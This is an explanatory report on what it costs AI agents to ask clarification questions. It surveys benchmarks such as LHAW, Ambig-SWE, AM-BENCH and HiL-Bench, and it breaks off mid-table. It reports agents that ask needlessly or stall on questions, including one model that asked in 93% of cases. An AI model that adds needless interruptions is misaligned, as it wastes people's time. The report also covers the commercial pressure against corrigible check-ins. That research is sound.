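# What it costs AI agents to ask for clarification, and how that cost is measured

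## What does an AI agent give up when it stops to ask?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The tools set it apart from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents as systems whose tools let them act, for instance by running code, calling other software or sending messages. People leave things out when they instruct agents, much as they do with colleagues. The agent can then guess what the person meant and carry on, or stop and ask. A wrong guess may spoil the result, but a question takes up the person's attention and often holds up the work.

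Researchers measure this trade-off with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The underlying idea predates language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites principles that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed in 1999 for software that shares control with its user. Such software should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals and use dialogue to settle the key uncertainties, while considering the cost of that dialogue. Misunderstandings matter more for agents because their tasks are much longer. A chatbot that misreads a request produces one bad answer, and the user tries again. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and every step based on a wrong assumption wastes more work and increases the risk of doing something irreversible, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out.

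### An incomplete request and someone to ask

Suppose a person tells an agent, "Book dinner for my friends in Chicago on Friday." This task is underspecified, meaning that the instruction leaves out information needed to do it correctly. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing information into four kinds, and the dinner request is missing some of each. The goal is unclear, since the person might want a reservation or only a shortlist. The request omits a constraint, the most anyone wants to pay. It also omits an input, the list of people who count as "my friends", and context that the whole group takes for granted, such as the fact that one of them eats no meat.

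Some gaps in an instruction do no harm. Pu and Lee's team, at the data company Scale AI, deleted pieces from complete instructions to make test tasks, then ran agents several times on each. If the agents failed every time, the team classed the missing piece as critical to the outcome. If they succeeded on some runs and reached a different result on others, the task was "divergent". If they succeeded every time, they could evidently infer what was missing, and the gap was "benign". The team discarded deletions that turned the instruction into a different but valid task. In the dinner example, a calendar showing that this group always eats at seven would make the missing hour a benign gap, and asking about it would waste the person's time.

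A clarification question is a request to the user for information the task needs, such as "How much does everyone want to spend?" In most benchmarks, the reply comes from a simulated user, a language model playing the person. In the LHAW tests, the simulated user has the original instruction and the pieces deleted from it. It answers questions about those pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. Similarly, in *MultiVerse* (2026), a more recent benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has hidden details such as the time of a family dinner and declines any question that goes beyond them.

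The simulator's role is kept narrow because improvisation can ruin the measurement. *MultiVerse* cites an audit that found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulated user in τ-bench, an older benchmark, and in 16% after its successor constrained the simulator's behaviour. But unlike most real users, a constrained simulator replies at once, always has the answer, and has nothing else to do. These benchmarks therefore measure the benefit of asking a question but omit most of the cost.

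### What a question costs

Pu and Lee's team name three costs: the interruption, the delay while the work waits, and a loss of trust when the agent asks too many questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, add the effort of answering. They treat it as a separate cost from the interruption because an agent in their model can keep looking for the answer after it sends a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person has then been interrupted but doesn't have to work out a reply.

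A question that takes one minute to answer can take up an hour of a person's time, because they also have to recover from the interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites earlier research that found software developers need 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes during architecture and security work.

Waiting for an agent also burdens the person, even before it asks a question. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve people at a large technology company who regularly use agents. Participants felt that watching the agent wasted their time, but leaving it scattered their attention. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven admitted to turning to their phones or social media. Because an agent may finish, stall or ask for something at any moment,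 a person who turns to other work has to keep track of both. Twelve interviews at one company can't show how common this is, but they suggest that an agent that might ask a question places a small burden on the person even when it doesn't ask.

The evidence for lost trust is the weakest. Pu and Lee's team assert that too many questions erode confidence, but they do not measure this. In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) found that two clarifying questions did not change general trust and raised satisfaction, although people then checked the answers less. Two questions are not many, so the experiment does not show whether asking more would reduce trust.

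The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking the person, for example by searching old emails for what the group spent last time. Wang and his co-authors treat this as a third option, beside asking and carrying on with other parts of the task, and penalize each attempt. Searching has diminishing returns because each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the emails contain the budget, and that a search finds it 80% of the time if they do. The first search then has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, a second search has only a 13% chance, and asking begins to look better.

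### Three test conditions

To find out what asking is worth, a benchmark runs the same tasks under three conditions. In one, the agent receives the complete instruction, and its success rate is the full-information score. In another it receives the incomplete instruction and has no way to ask, which gives the no-ask score. In the remaining condition the instruction is again incomplete, but the agent can put questions to the simulated user. Three quantities follow:

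- remaining loss = full-information score − score with asking
- gain = score with asking − no-ask score
- recovered share = gain ÷ (full-information score − no-ask score)

In early 2026, Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced, on tool-using tasks. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded (pass@3). The model scored 100% with full information, 47% when information was missing and it didn't ask, and 78% when it asked. Asking therefore recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost to missing information, or 58%, leaving a loss of 22 points.

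The full-information score of 100 was guaranteed, because the team kept only tasks that this model and two others had already solved at least once in three tries. Three fresh attempts at each task with the same complete instructions might well have scored a little lower. Some of the 22 points may therefore reflect ordinary unreliability, which better questions would not fix.

The deference penalty is what an agent loses, in success, time or human effort, because it defers to a person. It can be positive or negative, depending on what the agent is compared with. Opus 4.5's penalty was 22 points compared with an agent that had full information, but −31 points compared with a copy of itself that had to guess, meaning that deferring was better than guessing. Both figures describe the same runs, so a "cost of asking" is ambiguous unless the comparison is stated.

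The right comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing between a product that asks and one that doesn't should compare the asking agent with one that guesses, because no deployed agent already knows what its user forgot to mention. The score of an agent given full information is an upper limit. It shows how much the asking agent loses by asking the wrong questions or using the answers badly, and how much the user could have gained by writing a better instruction.

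None of these scores include anyone's time. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this. They study the value of information and the cost of questions separately, and leave it to future work to quantify the cost of the user's time.

### The same choice in minutes

Success and inconvenience can be compared once both are measured in the same unit. In the dinner example, we assume that a wrong guess leads to 60 minutes of cancelling the table, apologising and finding another table at short notice. A question takes 3 minutes of the person's effort, and the agent waits 20 minutes for the reply. We count all minutes equally, whoever spends them, and assume that the answer settles the matter.

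If the agent has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess loses 60 minutes, guessing loses 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes on average. Asking adds 3 minutes plus a 20-minute wait, or 23 minutes in total, so the agent should ask. If the agent can fill the wait with other work it would have had to do anyway, such as comparing menus or checking travel times, the wait delays nothing and asking adds only 3 minutes. With only a 10% chance of a wrong guess, guessing loses 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask only if it has that other work.

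| Chance of a wrong guess | Guess | Ask and wait idle | Ask and work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 23 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 6 minutes | 23 minutes | 3 minutes |

Here too, whether asking saves or loses time depends on the comparison and on how likely a guess is to be wrong. If a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, an agent that asks and waits idle is on average 7 minutes better off than one that guesses, and 23 minutes worse off than one that knew the budget from the start. If the chance is 10%, it is on average 17 minutes worse off than the guesser. Asking and guessing break even when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the 60 minutes a wrong guess wastes, equals the minutes lost by asking. That chance is about 38% for an agent that waits idle and 5% for one that keeps working.

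This is an example of what decision theorists call the value of information. An answer is worth the loss it prevents, and *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes the approach as weighing a question's expected benefit against the cost of communicating. At even odds, the answer about the budget is worth 30 minutes, so the agent should spend up to that long getting it.

What an agent does while it waits matters a great deal in this example. Wang and colleagues reach a similar result in their more general model, where having more independent work to do can make it worthwhile for an agent to ask sooner. But they also find that agents then make more demands on the person. In one of their examples, two coding agents working for the same developer have both stopped to ask a question. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine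 a coupon with a loyalty discount. Whichever question the developer takes up first, the other agent waits longer, so a question that seems to cause little delay to one task can cause more delay across all of the person's tasks.

The simple sums also leave out factors that can change the result. If the question interrupts a developer in the middle of a bug fix, 10–15 minutes of recovery raise the total for asking from 23 minutes to between 33 and 38, and guessing becomes the better choice when it has an even chance of being right. Counting all minutes equally, on the other hand, makes asking look worse than it should, because most people would rather have an agent idle for a minute than lose a minute themselves. If the agent's waiting time counts for a tenth of the person's, the total for asking falls to 5 minutes, and asking is better than guessing even when the guess has only a 10% chance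 of being wrong.

### Seeking information and seeking permission

An agent may also stop to ask for permission when it already has the information it needs. For example, an agent that knows the budget and has found a restaurant might still ask before paying a large deposit, because the deposit is non-refundable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also distinguishes pausing because an action is high-stakes or irreversible from pausing to resolve an ambiguity. Developers want both kinds of pause. Of the 203 surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

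People can approve a permission request with less thought than they need to answer a clarification question, because "yes" does not answer a question like "how much per head?" In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A permission request still interrupts the person, but it may get very little scrutiny.

An agent may also hand over a decision on which it already has a view. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clarification, in which the agent keeps control and seeks information, from deferral, in which another decision-maker takes over. Clarification is worthwhile when the expected gain in information exceeds the cost of the interaction. Deferral is worthwhile when the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. An unsure agent should therefore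 defer only if the person is likely to judge better.

The agent has narrowed the choice to two restaurants and prefers one. If its picks go wrong 20% of the time, its expected loss from choosing is 12 minutes. If the person's picks go wrong 10% of the time, their expected loss is 6 minutes, and 3 minutes of effort brings the total for deferring to 9, assuming no idle wait. The agent should therefore let the person choose. If a better agent erred as rarely as the person, it would lose 6 minutes by choosing and 9 by deferring, so it should pick the restaurant itself. Even the better agent would still need to find the person's budget or be told it.

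In practice, agents often stop for a mix of reasons. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own in late 2025 and early 2026. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13% of them, and getting approval before acting for 11%. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent may do this to learn a preference the user hasn't stated, or to let the user decide even though it already favours one approach. The boundaries between these categories are approximate because Claude did the sorting.

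### Why the size of the penalty matters

Agents that defer to people may have to compete with agents that don't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI systems safe, calls for corrigible agents, which cooperate when people correct them and, more broadly, keep people informed and in control. Such agents may have to check in more often than users would like. Users tolerate frequent check-ins today because agents are unreliable. As agents improve, users may come to prefer a product that doesn't interrupt them, even though check-ins also help people catch an agent that is misbehaving. The paper also warns that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much.

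A small penalty would weaken this argument considerably, while a large one would make every check-in a commercial disadvantage. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to measure such trade-offs on realistic tasks and reduce the penalty for safer designs.

The pressure to build agents that ask less should vary with the kind of question. When information is missing and the answer would be useful enough to justify asking, an agent that asks does better work than one that guesses, so developers have a reason to build it even without a safety motive. Requests for permission and deferrals by a confident agent offer the user less, because the agent would usually have done the right thing anyway. Usage data partly fit this pattern. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did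 so in more than 40%. But the experienced users still stepped in when they saw something going wrong, and they interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%.

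## How much success is lost by guessing, and how much does asking win back?

Three benchmarks have measured what agents lose by guessing. Each removes information from tasks with complete instructions but keeps the original tests, so an agent succeeds only if it delivers what the complete instructions specified. Agents could ask questions in one benchmark, had to ask in another, and could ask but got no answers in the third. This difference accounts for much of the spread in the results.

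### How LHAW removes information

The LHAW procedure, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, begins by taking an instruction apart. Google's Gemini 3 Flash lists the smallest pieces of information that an agent would depend on and labels each as goal, constraint, input or context. It also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how likely the agent is to recover the value by itself. Together they give a priority for removal:

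priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a required output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An input file may be just as critical, but the agent could find it by listing the folder, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Gemini 3 Flash then rewrites the instruction without one or two of these pieces. For example, one original task calls for a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells and horizontally centred values. With both details deleted, the agent has to change the header colour without being given a new one, and make sure that all values "are in their cells". A deletion can therefore leave an obvious gap that alerts the agent to the missing information.

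Finally, agents attempt each variant three times, and the procedure records which checkpoints each attempt passes. Variants that no attempt solves are classed as critical, and the rest as divergent or benign. When all the attempts fail in the same way, a language model checks whether they correctly completed a different task. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users. The team discards such variants because nothing in them would prompt a question. This keeps the test fair to the agents, but it excludes instructions that look complete and aren't, which real users surely send.

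The published set has 285 variants, made from three existing benchmarks:

| Source | Type of work | Original tasks | Variants | Critical / divergent / benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Using outside software tools | 100 | 100 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated software company | 13 | 85 | 40 / 30 / 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing code | 75 | 100 | 31 / 34 / 35 |

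Pu and colleagues chose these proportions, so the average loss depends on how many critical variants they included. It doesn't measure how often real instructions lack something important.

The simulated user is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On MCP-Atlas, it must say it isn't sure or can't remember when the complete instruction doesn't answer a question. The agents are told in their instructions that the task "may be missing critical information" and that they should ask for it. LHAW therefore measures how well agents ask after being alerted to possible gaps.

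### Results on MCP-Atlas

MCP-Atlas gives the cleanest comparison because each of its variants comes from a different task. The scores below are again pass@3 and come from models that their makers have since replaced.

| Model | Full information | No asking | Asking | Gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 31 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 32 | 55% |
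| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 26 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 32 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 21 | 43% |

Gemini 3 Pro's gain is less certain than the others because the paper gives it as 26 points in one place and 31 in another. The results by variant type, the results by number of deletions and the reported gain per question all match a gain of 26, but an average across models fits 31 better. If the gain is 31 points, the model's recovered share would be 57%.

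Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recovered share, but this may not mean that it asked the best questions. The tasks were selected so that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored 100 with full information. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not used in the selection, and they scored 87 and 93. If Opus 4.5 scored 90 on fresh attempts, the 31 points it recovered would be 72% of the gap instead of 58%. Differences of about ten points between models in this column therefore mean little.

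Almost all of the gain comes from the critical variants, where Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask. On divergent variants it rose from 73% to 77%, and on benign ones from 90% to 100%, a difference of two tasks. If MCP-Atlas had the same mix of variants as SWE-Bench Pro, with 31% critical instead of 50%, Opus 4.5's gain would shrink from 31 points to 22. Its recovered share would be nearly unchanged, at 56%, because the loss from guessing would also shrink. The recovered share is therefore better than the raw gain for comparing results across tests.

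The kind of missing information also mattered. Without asking, Opus 4.5 solved about 40% of the variants that lacked part of the goal, a constraint or an input, and asking added 31 to 43 percentage points. It solved 11 of the 12 variants with missing context both with and without asking. The sample is small, but the other models also did well on these variants, so agents could apparently work out most of the missing background knowledge themselves.

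### Why the gains differ between benchmarks

On TheAgentCompany, asking added only 4 to 7 points. Averaged over the five models, success was 66% with full information, 30% without asking and 37% with asking, so asking recovered about a fifth of the lost success. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs and gained only 6.5 points, so a reluctance to ask does not explain the small gain. Four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to reason or plan made little difference, and its success rate was between 37% and 40% with all of them.

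Part of the reason is that these tasks are hard even with complete instructions. Leading models had fully solved only 7 of the 33 tasks the team considered, so the team required only that models pass at least half of a task's checkpoints. An agent that learns the right file name still fails if it can't do the rest of the work. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because on the critical variants Opus 4.5 reached 20% by asking, against 54% with full information. The questions and answers evidently left out much of what the complete instructions would have told it.

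The models differed most on SWE-Bench Pro. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the variants whether or not it could ask, while GPT-5.2 solved 69% when it couldn't ask and 91% when it could. The simplest explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 also needed help less often, because it solved 45% of the supposedly critical variants without asking.

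GPT-5.2's gain of 22 points is probably too high. Without asking, it solved none of the 31 critical variants and all of the 69 others. That would happen if the team used GPT-5.2's own runs to sort the variants and then counted the same runs as its no-ask score. In that case, some variants are "critical" only because GPT-5.2 failed three times by chance, and it would have solved them on a fresh attempt without help. Its score after asking was also higher than its full-information score of 88%, although that score covers the 75 original tasks and not the 100 variants.

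Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average share of checkpoints passed was 7 points higher in the runs where it could have asked. Chance or the note about missing information must have caused that gain. The gains of 4 to 7 points on TheAgentCompany, where 7 points is six variants, may not come from asking either.

### Gain per question

An agent can recover a lot of lost success by asking about everything, so Pu and colleagues measure the gain per question. They divide the gain in percentage points by the total number of questions in all runs. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions, a gain of 0.17 points per question, while GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480, a gain of 0.07.

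The gain per question depends on the number of tasks in the test. If Sonnet 4.5 had behaved the same way on 200 tasks of the same kind instead of 100, it would still have gained about 32 points, but it would have asked about 372 questions, and its gain per question would have fallen to 0.09. The figure can therefore rank models on one set of tasks, but not across sets of different sizes. Counting additional tasks solved per question would fix this, because the number of additional tasks solved and the number of questions both grow with the size of the test. On a set of 100 tasks, the two measures are equal.

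Another problem is that the gains per question Pu and colleagues report for TheAgentCompany are roughly twice what the models' question rates imply. They report 0.24 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest value in the study. But it asked questions in 18% of 255 runs, averaging 1.06 in each of those runs, or about 49 questions in total. Dividing its gain of 4.8 points by 49 gives 0.10 points per question.

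Even when calculated correctly, the gain per question averages useful and useless questions together and leaves out the burden on the person answering. It also varies with the prompt, since Sonnet 4.5 asked more or fewer questions depending on how busy its instructions made the user sound.

### What goes wrong with the questions

Faults in how agents ask may partly explain why asking recovers only about half of the loss, even though the simulated user has every missing detail and answers at once. Pu and colleagues had a language model judge the MCP-Atlas runs that contained questions. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. The judge flagged poorly formed questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs, compared with 63% of Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2 was also the most likely to ask too much, in 38% of its runs, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most likely to ask too little, in 31%.

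Comparing the failed runs with all the runs gives a better idea of which faults matter. Opus 4.5 asked about the wrong thing in 68% of its failed runs, against 39% of all its runs, and asked too little in 54%, against 25%. Poorly formed questions were about as common in its failed runs (62%) as in all its runs (63%). Bundled questions may annoy a person, but a language model playing the user can answer all the parts at once.

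Agents sometimes failed to use a correct answer. The judge flagged this in 12% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs with questions, and in 41% of the ones that failed. Pu and colleagues suggest that missing information can also cause further failures later, once work has begun. The judge's labels give little support for this, since it flagged badly timed questions in at most 4% of any model's runs. However, the judge is a language model, and they report no check of its labels against human judgement.

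### When agents have to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed the agent's choice of whether to ask. The Carnegie Mellon team took 500 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bug reports and feature requests that human reviewers had judged complete. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each one as a short summary that conveyed the general problem but left out enough detail that a coding agent could not solve it.

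Agents then worked under three conditions: with the full report, with the summary alone, or with the summary and a simulated user. In the last condition, the agent had to ask the user questions, in at most three exchanges. Without this requirement, the models almost never asked anything, even when the summary was plainly inadequate.

All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked than when they worked from the summary alone, but significantly fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, came closest to its full-report score, solving about 62% of the problems when it asked, or 89% as many as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-report scores, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Llama's 54% is relative to a very low score, since it solved only about 5% of the problems even with help.

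These percentages are much higher than the recovered shares on MCP-Atlas, but they divide the score with asking by the full-information score, so they include problems the agent could have solved by guessing. By this measure, Opus 4.5 would score 78% on MCP-Atlas, where its recovered share is 58%. The improvement of "up to 74%" in the abstract of *Ambig-SWE* (ICLR 2026) is a third measure, the gain relative to the no-ask score. By that measure, Opus 4.5's rise from 47 to 78 is an improvement of 66%.

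Several features of the design affect the size of the gap. The summaries contain fewer error messages and code snippets than the vague reports that real users write, which makes guessing harder than usual. On the other hand, some models may have seen these public problems in training and memorized the missing details. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which even the full report sometimes left out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems when it asked for the files and 38% when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 usually found the files by itself, and the difference was smaller, with 67% solved when it asked and 61% when it didn't.

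Asking improved the agents' results but did not shorten their work. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it asked and 65 when it guessed, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 either way.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Requiring an agent to ask questions doesn't show whether it would have recognized the need on its own. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which agents received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. A good agent would ask only when it received the summary. The instructions encouraged questions at one of three levels, from a neutral note to a warning that success depended on having every detail. The table shows each model's results at the level where it did best.

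| Model | Encouragement | Accuracy | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Neutral | 69% | 30% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Llama and Qwen 3 Coder were both about 50% accurate at deciding whether to ask, which is what tossing a coin would give. Llama asked nearly every time, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Yet when Qwen 3 Coder was forced to ask, it used the answers well and solved about 55% of the problems, so using an answer is evidently a separate skill from noticing the need for one.

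Stronger encouragement to ask did not always help. It made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask about more of the complete reports, while DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more it was encouraged. With the neutral note, even Claude Sonnet 4 did not ask about 44% of the summaries, so in ordinary use it would miss much of the benefit it showed when it had to ask. The summaries also had much less detail than the reports, so a single missing detail in a long instruction would probably be harder to spot.

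### When nobody answers

More recent models still rarely ask when nobody tells them to. In October 2026, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues) tested five models: two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it sees. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Three runs of every combination made 20,160 runs in total.

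A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and also obeyed all the restrictions in the complete instruction, including any that it had not seen. The average success rate was 76.5% with complete instructions and fell steeply in every other condition:

| What was unclear | Observed success | Runs with a question | Estimated success if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
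| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Guessing also used more computing. Agents processed an average of 181,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) when the context was ambiguous and 107,000 when the instruction was complete. Much of the difference may come from searching through several plausible sources.

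The 0% for missing constraints is partly due to how the team wrote the tasks. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting, and the complete instruction forbids it to open certain protected files. The incomplete version drops the ban and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". The scoring still counts opening those files as a violation. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks in this condition, but every finished run broke a rule the agent did not know about. Few agents asked, and it is hard to see what would have prompted them to.

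How often agents asked depended as much on the harness, the software around the model, as on the model itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of incomplete tasks with the NullClaw harness and in 3% with OpenClaw. A low rate of asking may therefore reflect the harness rather than the model's judgement.

### Can a question count as an answer?

No one replied to the agents' questions in this study, so the last column of the table is an estimate. If a run contained no question, Huang and colleagues kept its actual result. If it contained one, they replaced the result with the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. In symbols, with C equal to 1 for a run that asked and 0 otherwise, J its actual result and F the average with complete instructions:

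estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

When the goal was missing, for instance, agents asked a question in 32% of runs. Nearly all of those runs had failed, and the formula assigned the failed ones an average success rate of about 80%. This raised the estimated success rate across all runs with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%.

The method uses no simulated user, so none can distort the comparison. But it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. It also does not count any violation the agent committed before asking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

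The other two benchmarks can test the assumption, because their agents did get answers. GPT-5.2 asked in 280 of its 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. On average it passed 40% of checkpoints without asking and 85% with full information. If asking had restored full performance in all 280 runs, it would have added about 42 points. It added 23, a little over half of that. In the Carnegie Mellon test every agent had to ask, so the formula would have predicted that they would all reach 100% of the full-information score. They reached between 54% and 89%.

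Neither comparison is exact. Agents that ask without being told to, as in the study by Huang and colleagues, may ask at better times and ask more useful questions. But both tests suggest the estimates are too high. Across the six incomplete conditions, the formula adds 9 points to success on average. If real answers produced only a little over half of that gain, success would rise by about 5 points.

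Another flaw in the estimated gain is that it overstates how much asking improves on guessing. Many agents that asked stopped when no reply came, and the study counts these runs as failures, though a few would have succeeded if the agents had guessed. In the missing-goal condition, runs without a question succeeded about 16% of the time. If the agents that asked had guessed equally well, the no-ask score would be about 16% instead of 12.5%, and the estimated gain would fall from 24 points to about 20.

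### How far the results agree

All three benchmarks show large losses from incomplete instructions and only partial recovery through questions. Agents that asked more often recovered more. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information score. Opus 4.5, which was warned that information might be missing, asked in 63% of its MCP-Atlas runs and reached 78%. The agents that were neither required to ask nor warned asked in 14% of runs and reached only 37%, even by Huang and colleagues' generous estimate. The models and tasks also differed, so the frequency of questions can't explain all of the variation, but in each case a good part of the loss came from agents not asking.

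Studies agree less about which gaps do the most harm. Missing context hardly mattered on MCP-Atlas, but it cut success from 76.5% to 19.4% in Huang and colleagues' study. Much of this disagreement is about labels. Huang and colleagues count the data and sources that the agent should use as "context", while Pu and colleagues call them inputs, and missing inputs also did serious harm on MCP-Atlas.

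The benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether a vague instruction is worse than one with a detail missing. Huang and colleagues found lower success when information was missing than when it was vague, for goals, context and constraints alike. Pu and colleagues found the reverse on TheAgentCompany, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the variants with a detail deleted but only 19% when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. The ambiguous instructions in Huang and colleagues' tasks still narrowed the choice to a few possibilities, which made a lucky guess more likely. A phrase like "the file" adds no information and hides the fact that a detail is missing, so the agent may confidently pick the wrong file instead of asking.

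## What do missed and needless questions cost?

An agent can fail to ask about something it needs to know, or waste a person's time by asking about something it doesn't. Success rates such as those from LHAW reflect only the missed questions, because a simulated user answers needless ones without penalty. In April 2026, a team at Scale AI, the company behind LHAW, released HiL-Bench, a benchmark that counts both errors. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* that asking too much is as bad as asking too little, since using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

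### Tasks that defeat guessing

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half require a database query. Annotators planted three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap or contradiction that the agent cannot resolve without a person. Missing information accounts for 42% of them, such as a request for the number of "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

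Agents discover most blockers only as they work. To check this, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the text.

Every blocker had to pass seven checks. It had to be plausible in real work, prevent a correct result, have exactly one resolution, and arise naturally from the task. The agent also had to be unable to guess the answer, find it anywhere in its environment, or infer it from the answer to another blocker. The team rejected common defaults, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer would guess them. The team also tested each task as a whole, requiring that models pass it at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least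 one model pass it close to 90% of the time with every answer supplied.

Agents ask their questions through a tool that is stricter than most simulated users. The tool uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A broad question gets no answer, and a question that covers several blockers gets the answer to only one.

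The tool also wrongly rejects some valid questions. It accepted 91% of them in a check against human labels. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks one valid question about each of four blockers will get all four answers 69% of the time (0.91⁴), unless it rephrases the rejected questions.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with three quantities:

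- precision = questions that hit a blocker ÷ all questions asked
- recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low recall means that the agent missed blockers, and low precision means that it asked needless questions. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and resolves four. Its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88 = 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. Asking too few questions also lowers the score. An agent that asks one good question about the same task and stops has perfect precision but 20% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

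### The gap in April 2026

The team tested four models, all since replaced, with the same harness. Full-information and asking scores are pass@3.

| Model | Work | Full information | Asking | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% | 6.6 |
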